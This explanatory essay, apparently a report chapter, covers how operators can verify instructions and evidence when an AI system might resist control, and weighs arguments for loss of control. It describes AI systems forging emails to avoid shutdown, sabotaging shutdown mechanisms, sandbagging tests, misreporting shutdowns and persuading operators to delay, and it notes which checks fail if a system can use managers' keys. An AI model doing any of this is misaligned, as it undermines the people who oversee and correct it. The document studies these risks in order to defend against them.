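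Hardware attestation gives evidence of what software a computer is running. As the computer starts, a protected chip records a hash of each piece of software that loads. A verifier sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hashes, using a key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. The verifier then compares the hashes with those of the approved software and checks the chip maker's certificate.

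A successful attestation check shows that the computer loaded the approved software, but not that the software is safe or that nobody has exploited a fault in it since it started. An operator who has shut down an AI system could use attestation to confirm that a server has restarted without it, but only for servers the operator knows about.

### An order to shut down, and a message that denies it

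Suppose a water company uses an AI system to schedule its pumps. At 2:10 a.m. the operator on duty receives an email from the head of operations, ordering her to shut the system down at once. Four minutes later, a second email from the same address says the first was forged and the system must keep running. The AI system reads maintenance reports in the company's mailboxes, so it may be able to send email too.

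She cannot tell from the wording whether the second email is genuine. A manager who has just discovered a forgery would write it, but so would an AI system that is trying to stay switched on. A detector of AI-written text would not help either, since a real manager might have used a chatbot to write the order.

She has to decide what to do while she checks. Let *p* be the probability that the order is genuine, *H* the harm from leaving a faulty system on during the checks, and *S* the cost of stopping a healthy one. Stopping immediately is the better choice on average if

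pH > (1 − p)S

If running the pumps by hand costs $2,000 and leaving a faulty system on could burst pipes worth $50,000, she should stop it whenever *p* is above about 4%. For an AI system that controls hospital ventilators, the two figures might be reversed, which would put the threshold at about 96%. It makes sense for the company to work out the threshold in advance, because an operator with two contradictory emails and a few minutes to decide is unlikely to do it well.

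Four checks are available. The times below are rough guesses for a company whose managers live nearby.

| Check | Time | What it can settle | If the AI system has access to the keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the signature on both emails | Seconds | Which email somebody signed with the manager's key | Fails, because the system can sign either email |
| Call the manager on a number from a printed list | 5 minutes, or longer if she is asleep | Whether she sent the order | Works if the system cannot reach the phone line or imitate her convincingly |
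| Get approval from two managers | 15 to 30 minutes | Whether two people with authority want the shutdown | Fails if both approve with keys that the system can use |
| Send someone to the site | An hour or more | What the pumps are doing and whether the system is off | Works, provided the inspector reads the gauges and not the system's display |

The operator checks the signatures first because it takes almost no time. If the order has a valid signature and the denial has none, she has good reason to follow the order, as long as it contains a date and a serial number so that nobody can resend an old one. If both signatures are valid, either the manager sent both emails or someone else can use the manager's key, and the operator still can't tell whether to follow the order.

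The most misleading result is a valid signature on the denial alone. It is strong evidence that the order was forged only if the AI system cannot use the manager's key. If it can, it can sign a false denial as easily as she can sign a true one, so the signature is not evidence of either. The operator therefore needs to know where the key is stored. A key on a device that the manager carries, and that signs only when she presses a button, is much safer than one on the company's mail server.

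The call usually settles which email is genuine. The operator must find the number herself, because a number in either email could lead to the forger. She also can't rely on recognising the voice. Young and colleagues describe progress towards realistic real-time imitations of anyone's voice and face, so a code phrase that she and the person she is calling agreed on in person is better evidence. The phone line must also be separate from any computer network the AI system can reach, or the call may be no safer than the emails.

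Requiring two managers to approve an instruction helps only if their keys are independent. If the AI system has a 2% chance of being able to use each key, its chance of being able to use both is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. If both keys are on the same server, the chance is still 2%. Requiring two approvals also makes a shutdown easier to delay, since the system only has to keep one manager from seeing the request. The company could instead let one person stop the system and require two to restart it. Anyone who stole a single key could then halt the pumps repeatedly. That is tolerable if a needless stop costs $2,000, but not if the system runs ventilators.

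Someone who inspects the pumps in person can see whether they are running dangerously and switch them to manual control. The inspection cannot reveal who sent the emails, but it may make that question less important. Inspection is the slowest check, though it is the only one left if the phones are down and the keys are suspect.

### Privacy and people without credentials

Signed records can expose the people who make them. A photographer who documents police violence may need to prove that her footage is genuine without revealing her name, and a certificate tied to her camera might connect all her pictures. C2PA says that its core standard does not require anyone's identity, and that a human rights organisation can remove identifying details and sign the edited version. Viewers then have to trust the organisation. Apple's approach similarly requires trust in Apple, because its promise of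 anonymity depends on the company's own servers. Microsoft has released a prototype of stronger methods for hiding the signer.

Attackers could also use agent identifiers to target particular agents and their users. The main worry with personhood credentials is the issuer's power. A government that can refuse a credential could exclude someone from every website that demands one, and people without official documents may be unable to get one. Having several independent issuers would reduce this power, as would requiring credentials only for services that need them. However, one person may be able to get a credential from each issuer, which would weaken the limit on fake accounts.

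Price is another barrier. Sony opened its service to individual photographers on 2 December 2026. Digitec's *Sony launches authenticity proof for photos* puts the cost of the signing licence and a basic subscription at almost 100 Swiss francs a year, and the service works with only ten camera models. Google's current Pixel phones add credentials to every photo from the camera app by default. According to Young and colleagues, California will require manufacturers to offer provenance data to users of cameras and phones produced for sale there from January 2028.

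Wider use of content credentials would help most people but could hurt those left without them. A missing credential means almost nothing if only 5% of genuine news photographs have one, but if 95% do, a witness with an old phone will look suspicious. C2PA insists that it does not want a two-tier system, but it answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials. Young and colleagues recommend research on how to keep authentic pictures without provenance, including footage of atrocities, from being discredited.

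Footage is hardest to authenticate where the internet is down, as it was in parts of Iran during the war. Witnesses there cannot use an online signing service, so they depend on signatures made on their own devices, which are the least secure kind. Better chips in cheap phones would help. Until these chips are common, investigators will need to compare witnesses' footage with other pictures, satellite images and testimony.

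### What each tool needs

In the table below, an uncooperative AI system is one that will not identify itself, may falsify its own reports, and uses whatever keys and channels it can reach.

| Tool | What a successful check proves | Whose cooperation it needs | Does it work if the AI system is uncooperative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | That content resembles AI output, with some error rate | Nobody's, beyond whoever runs the detector | Sometimes, but less well on new generators and edited output |
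| Watermark | That a particular company's system probably produced the content | The developer and whoever runs the generator | Yes on the developer's servers, but not on a copied open-weight model |
| Content Credentials | Which key signed a file, and that nobody has changed it since | The signer, the certificate authority and the checking tool | Yes, if the system cannot use the signing key |
| Personhood credential | That an issuer accepted the holder as a person | The issuer, the holder and the website | Only if no holder lends or sells a credential to it |
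| Agent identifier | Which agent acted, and for whom | The deployer and the services it contacts | Only if something outside the agent attaches the identifier |
| Signed instruction | That someone with the key gave this exact order | The person who gives the order | Yes, if the system cannot use the key |
| Tamper-evident log | That nobody has changed old entries | Whoever writes the log and whoever keeps the latest hash | Yes, if the system controls neither |
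| Hardware attestation | Which software a particular computer loaded | The chip maker and the computer's owner | Yes on known computers with intact chips, but not on hidden copies |
| Call on a separate channel | That a known person confirms the order | The person called | Yes, if the system can neither reach the channel nor imitate the person |
| Two-person approval | That two authorised people agree | Both people | Yes, if their keys and channels are independent |
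| Inspection on site | The physical state of one place at one time | Whoever controls access to the site | Yes, but only for that place |

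## Whether the arguments for loss of control support this concern

Signed orders, separate phone lines and site inspections can all work against an uncooperative AI system, provided that someone sets them up beforehand. How much anyone should worry depends on how likely such systems are and whether people would notice them in time. The best-known arguments about losing control concern AI systems that seek power. Anyone who also worries that people will mistake those systems' output for reality has to defend five premises:

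1. Some released systems will be able to resist direction.
2. Some of them will tend to do so.
3. People will deploy them with the access they need.
4. The people who would correct them depend on evidence that the systems can shape.
5. The available checks will not restore reliable judgement in time.

In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control, which match the first three premises. AI systems must have sufficient capabilities, tend to use them harmfully, and be deployed in a way that gives them the opportunity. The last two premises are about the operators, and they matter because a system needs much less power to defy operators who believe its reports than to defy operators who are trying to stop it.

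Experts disagree about how likely the whole scenario is. According to Bengio and colleagues, some consider even human extinction plausible. Others consider such outcomes implausible, either because they think AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour. As AI systems improve, sceptics who doubt their capabilities should become more worried, but those who rely on monitoring can remain unconcerned until it fails.

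### Whether systems could resist

Bengio and colleagues list seven capabilities that could help an AI system undermine human control: acting autonomously, deceiving people, inferring what people believe, understanding its own situation, evading oversight, persuading people and copying itself. Deception, inferring beliefs, evading oversight and persuasion all concern what people see or believe, so the premise about capability already contains part of the premise about evidence. The two premises are not independent, because progress in these four capabilities makes both more likely.

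The July agents evaded restrictions for days, though they were not released systems and OpenAI could stop them once it understood what was happening. This is good evidence that AI systems can resist people who are not paying attention. There is no comparable case of a system withstanding a determined attempt to stop it by people who knew what it was doing.

Defenders will also have AI systems. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that the importance of a system's hacking skill depends on the defences of its own time. He also notes that some routes to power, such as manufacturing and laboratory research, need infrastructure that is hard to hide. If the defenders have better tools and far more computing power, a rogue system might never gain much power.

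But the defenders' advantage isn't guaranteed. Making an AI system safe may require more money or reduce its performance, a burden researchers call an alignment tax, and Carlsmith warns that this could make careful organisations fall behind reckless ones. Defenders who use one AI system to inspect another must also decide whether to believe the inspector's report. The premise is therefore well supported when people overlook the resistance, but still speculative when they are actively fighting it.

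### Why a system might resist

Someone could tell an AI system to resist human control. Bengio and colleagues mention malice, the belief that people should have less control over AI, and emotional attachment to a chatbot as possible motives. Nobody knows how common these motives are or whether the people who have them could direct a capable system. But the premise requires only that some systems resist, and anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can try to make it do so.

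A system could also acquire the wrong goal by accident. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned to go to that location, which earned the same reward during training as collecting the coin.

The more general argument is instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued, in a 2012 definition that Turner and colleagues quote, that some intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. An agent that proves theorems and an agent that sells shoes would both benefit from more money and computing power, and neither can achieve its goal if someone switches it off.

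*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this claim. In its model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward possible. The power of a state is, roughly, how well an optimal agent starting there would do on average across many possible sets of rewards. States that give the agent more options have more power. For example, if each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect 1/2, an agent that can settle in the better of two states can expect 2/3, and one that can choose among *n* states can expect *n*/(*n* + 1).

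Suppose an agent can either let its operators switch it off or carry on and settle in one of two other states. The rewards 5, 3 and 1 can be assigned to these three final states in six ways. Being switched off receives the 5 in two of them, so in the other four an agent that maximises its long-run average reward avoids shutdown. With 99 other final states instead of two, the agent would accept shutdown in only 1% of the assignments. Turner and colleagues prove the general result with a similar symmetry argument. For every set of rewards that favours the smaller group of options, swapping some rewards produces a set that favours the larger group. In the video game Pac-Man, the best policy for most reward functions avoids being caught by the ghosts, although few of these functions resemble the game's real score.

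Real AI systems are rarely optimal, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to many other ways of making decisions, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the prediction still applies to trained systems only insofar as they optimise the reward function used in training. The agent that ignored the moved coin had learned to do something other than optimise its reward function.

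The word "most" is a bigger problem, because the theorem counts possible reward functions and developers do not pick one at random. In the example with three final states, they could give the highest reward to being switched off whenever an operator asks. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that nobody yet understands formally when seeking power in their sense takes power away from others. For example, a robot that keeps its battery charged has more options without threatening anyone.

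Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* separates two claims that Bostrom's definition combines: that power would improve an agent's chances of achieving many different goals, and that agents will pursue it. The first can be true without the second. For example, nearly everyone could use more money, but few people rob banks to get it.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to test the thesis by asking what rational agents with randomly selected desires would choose. He found that they tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve their current desires and keep more options open later. He concluded that these tendencies at best weakly support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

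Even the claim that an agent has reason to preserve its goals is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that an agent that abandons a goal does not fail to take the means to its goals, because the abandoned goal is no longer one of its goals. An obvious reply is that an agent that foresees the change has a reason, while it still has the old goal, to prevent anything that would stop it from achieving that goal.

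Other critics accept some convergence but doubt how far it goes. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to nation states, which seek power without destroying all their competitors, perhaps because they care a little about people elsewhere. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because states start wars even when they don't try to exterminate their rivals.

Together these objections seriously weaken the claim that advanced AI systems will seize power by default, but they have much less force against the premise that some systems will sometimes resist. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in most of Palisade's initial trials. Observations like this support the premise better than any theorem about random goals.

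### Who would give it access

Bengio and colleagues identify three features of a deployment that affect the risk: how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources and channels the AI system can use, and which actions it is allowed to take. A chatbot that answers customers' questions has little opportunity to copy itself, while an agent that manages a company's cloud computing accounts has much more.

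Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to push organisations to give AI systems wider access. They think society would then probably enter a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could acquire, enough access and capability to cause a loss of control, and only a trigger is missing. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so perfect alignment would not remove the danger. They think society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever.

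Whether loss of control becomes likely over time depends on how the yearly risk changes. A constant risk of 1% a year gives a 63% chance of at least one event in a century, but if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never exceeds 2%. The theoretical argument cannot establish whether safety will improve quickly enough to keep up with wider deployment.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic about access. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform society over decades, because organisations adapt slowly however fast laboratories develop the technology. They argue that an AI system would have to perform reliably in less important work before anyone trusted it with critical decisions, so a system that carried out instructions in destructive ways would fail long before it controlled anything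 important. They also argue that permissions, monitoring and fail-safe mechanisms can keep people in control even when a system is not perfectly aligned. Both men contributed to the International AI Safety Report, so they disagree with colleagues who worked from much of the same evidence.

Adoption figures fit parts of both views. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week and that general-purpose AI has spread through the United States faster than the internet did. But reported use varied across American industries, from 18% in information to 1.4% in construction and agriculture. Asking a chatbot for advice is also very different from letting it run a power grid.

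Expanding trust gradually also requires reliable trial results. Carlsmith describes a system with long-term goals that behaves well for years after deployment because seeking power openly would risk detection. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models now often recognise when they are being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. A system that can adjust its results in this way can influence its own track record. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger for work whose results are hard to fake, such as delivering parcels, than for work that people judge mainly by the system's own reports.

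### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith assigned probabilities to a six-premise argument about AI systems that plan, understand the value of power, and outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| What happens by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
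| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones and still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That outcome drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% |

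Multiplying them gives the estimate:

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith published the 5% figure in April 2021 and raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, without giving new figures for the individual premises. He calls the numbers subjective and unstable. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

Dividing an argument into more premises also tends to lower the estimate, because people hesitate to give any claim a probability close to 100%. Carlsmith tried a three-premise version with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. But he deliberately kept his numbers consistent, so this is not an independent check. He also points out that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises is false, which makes the product a lower bound.

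His figures can be used to estimate how much false evidence would matter. He put only 40% on complete disempowerment because he expects people to react to earlier failures with product recalls, new laws and international agreements. If fabricated records made those failures hard to recognise, and so raised the 40% to 80%, the product would be about 10%. Even if correction were certain to fail, the product would be only about 13%.

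The third and fourth premises would probably change too. Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment unless a system deceives its testers, and he expects people to respond to early warnings before the damage reaches $1 trillion. False evidence could weaken both safeguards, so 13% isn't an upper limit. Still, unreliable evidence only increases the danger from systems that are already able and inclined to seek power.

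### Whether recordings keep people honest

The fourth premise is that people depend on evidence the systems can shape. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), the philosopher Regina Rini argues that recordings support our trust in what people tell us. A recording can correct a false statement, as when a video contradicts a politician who denies making a remark. People are also more careful about the truth when they know a recording might expose them. If anyone can dismiss a recording as a deepfake, both effects weaken, and even testimony that nobody recorded becomes less reliable.

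Habgood-Coote replies that recordings were never trustworthy by themselves. People have manipulated photographs for as long as photography has existed. Photographs were useful as evidence because of social practices, such as journalists checking where a picture came from and editors dismissing people who faked one. On this view, deepfakes are a problem to solve through those practices.

The photograph of the graves in Minab partly supports each side, because investigators authenticated it, but only after people had dismissed it as AI-generated. The disagreement is largely about speed, since social practices may well adapt over a decade but may not help much during the first days of a war.

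Both philosophers' accounts are harder to apply to an AI agent's report. A politician who lies fears exposure, but an agent has no career to lose. Its developer may retrain it and the company that deploys it may lose customers, so the discipline Rini describes would have to act mainly on companies, for instance through legal liability for what their agents report. The practices Habgood-Coote describes also depend on a record that someone outside the dispute can examine. Neither account is very reassuring when the agent's own log is the only record.

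### What AI persuasion can do

An AI system can talk people into a bad decision even when they have accurate evidence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments involving 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three experiments, listeners rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with a person or an AI system, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

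The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The top persuaders in the three expert groups could win up to £1,000.

| Persuaders | Shift in listeners' views compared with the control group | AI's lead |
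|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Forty-three debaters received coaching in which they practised against the AI system that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was not statistically significant.

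The AI systems' advantage apparently came from how much they wrote. They produced 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to human message length and speed, the systems lost their lead over the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

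For someone supervising an AI system, the results on accuracy are more worrying than the lead over debaters. The total number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners also seemed almost unable to tell when a persuader was giving false information. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

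In the fourth experiment, listeners could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted listeners from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI systems nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. This is reassuring about elections that are months away, but it offers less protection to an operator who must decide within ten minutes whether to shut a system down.

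The study tests such an operator only indirectly. Its listeners were paid volunteers discussing policy with strangers, and many policy questions have no answer that anyone can check. An engineer who knows the pumps has a stake in being right and can look at a gauge. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is a weak test of that prediction. But knowledge of the issue gave listeners only limited protection. AI's lead was 5.4 points among those who knew more about it and 7.0 points among those who knew less.

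The experiment with shorter, slower messages also suggests a simple precaution. An operator could require an agent to answer objections to a shutdown in 50 words and to back each claim with a reading from an instrument the agent does not control. This would give the operator fewer claims to check before deciding. It would not make the agent honest, and the restricted AI systems in the experiment were still as persuasive as elite debaters.

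### What physical evidence and institutions can do

The fifth premise is that checks will come too late. This is far from obvious, because there are tools that can defeat an uncooperative system. Physical evidence is especially useful because a false report does not change what happened. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of Volkswagen diesel cars on the road and found far more nitrogen oxides than the rules allowed. The cars had passed their official laboratory tests because their software recognised the test conditions and reduced emissions only then.

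But Volkswagen had been selling such cars in the US for more than six years when regulators announced the violation in September 2015. The delay came mostly from too few people checking the right thing, since the researchers could make the measurement with portable equipment as soon as somebody thought to do it.

Regular spot checks can shorten the delay. Suppose the finance team's agent reports that suppliers have delivered everything on their invoices, but 5% of those reports are false. A clerk who goes to the warehouse and checks 50 randomly chosen deliveries each week has a 92% chance of finding a false report in the first week (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If only 0.5% of the reports are false, the chance is 22% a week, and the clerk would take between four and five weeks on average to find one. Spot checks therefore work well against repeated false reports but poorly against a single critical one,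 so the team should check a reported shutdown directly.

Institutions keep separate records and have their own reasons to object. A supplier complains when a payment doesn't arrive, and a bank investigates missing money. Hugging Face discovered the July attack before OpenAI did, even though OpenAI had far better access to the agents. To hide a theft, an AI system would have to deceive all of these organisations at once, and some of them would lose money if they believed it.

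That protection weakens if a company, its bank and its auditor all use the same AI model to read invoices, because one forged invoice could pass all three checks. Even METR's investigators had to leave much of their reading to AI agents because there were too many transcripts for people to get through.

How much time people have depends on the harm. The finance team can lose a few weeks' payments and recover. A water company may have only minutes before a pipe bursts, so it needs limits that work before anyone has found out what is true, such as a mechanical valve that opens when the pressure gets too high. The fifth premise is probably false when the harm is slow or recoverable and people keep and check independent records. It is much more plausible when the harm is fast or permanent, or when nobody has kept a record that the system could not alter.

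### Which arguments depend on false evidence

Some arguments that people could lose control of AI systems only work if those systems can shape the evidence their operators see. Others would work even if every operator had perfect information.

| How people lose control | Does it require false evidence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A system overpowers people who know what it is doing | No | Knowing about the system does not give them the means to stop it. |
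| Copies of a dangerous open-weight model spread | No | Its developer may understand the danger and still be unable to recall the copies. |
| Many agents react to one another faster than people can intervene | No | The damage is done before anyone can use the information. |
| A system behaves well until people give it enough access to act against them | Yes | They would withhold the access if they knew how it would behave. |
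| A system falsely reports that it has shut down | Yes | Its operators would keep trying to stop it if they knew it was running. |
| A system persuades its operators to postpone a shutdown | Usually | It has to give them a false picture of the risks, though it might use only true statements. |
| People gradually hand important decisions to AI systems | No | They may see what is happening and still have reasons to continue. |

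Better verification would therefore do little about a dangerous model that has already spread or agents that act too fast. It would help most against systems that need people's cooperation and would lose it if people knew the truth.

False evidence can still make the other cases worse. A developer that cannot recall its model can at least warn people, but the warning is less useful if forged warnings are circulating, as they were in Tehran.

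### Losing control without deception

The last case in the table does not require a hostile AI system. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems take over work that people used to do. Chin and colleagues summarise the result as a civilisation in which people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. People's influence could decline relative to that of AI systems, or in absolute terms.

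Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems did most of the work, a government might raise most of its revenue from a few AI companies and have less reason to listen to everyone else. Each step toward this could be a sensible choice for whoever made it. Managers who disliked where the process was leading might still automate, because their company could otherwise lose its customers to one that did.

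Accurate information would not necessarily stop this, because citizens could read correct statistics about falling wages and still lack the bargaining power to change anything. This route requires only a weaker version of one of the five premises, the one about access, in which people hand over decisions because it is useful or because their competitors have done so. It could happen even if the AI systems followed every instruction and reported honestly.

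The evidence so far is early and shows only that individuals can lose skills or attention, which is far less than a society losing control of its government. In one study cited by Bengio and colleagues, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without assistance was about 6% lower three months after they began using AI support. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

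Narayanan and Kapoor's view is a natural reply here too. If AI spreads over decades, voters and legislators have time to notice the problem and change taxes, labour laws or the rules on who may make which decisions. People have kept political power through earlier waves of automation, but those machines still needed many workers, who could strike. It is uncertain whether people would keep comparable leverage over an economy that could run without them, and a slow transition would help only if they acted before losing that leverage.

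Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring and strengthening people's influence and limiting that of AI systems. Measurement could start with ordinary records. A hospital could track how often doctors overrule its AI system and how often the doctors turn out to be right when they do. A ministry could publish the share of benefit decisions that an official examined. If that share fell from 40% to 2% over ten years, the ministry would have an accurate record of officials giving up control, even if no AI system had resisted them.
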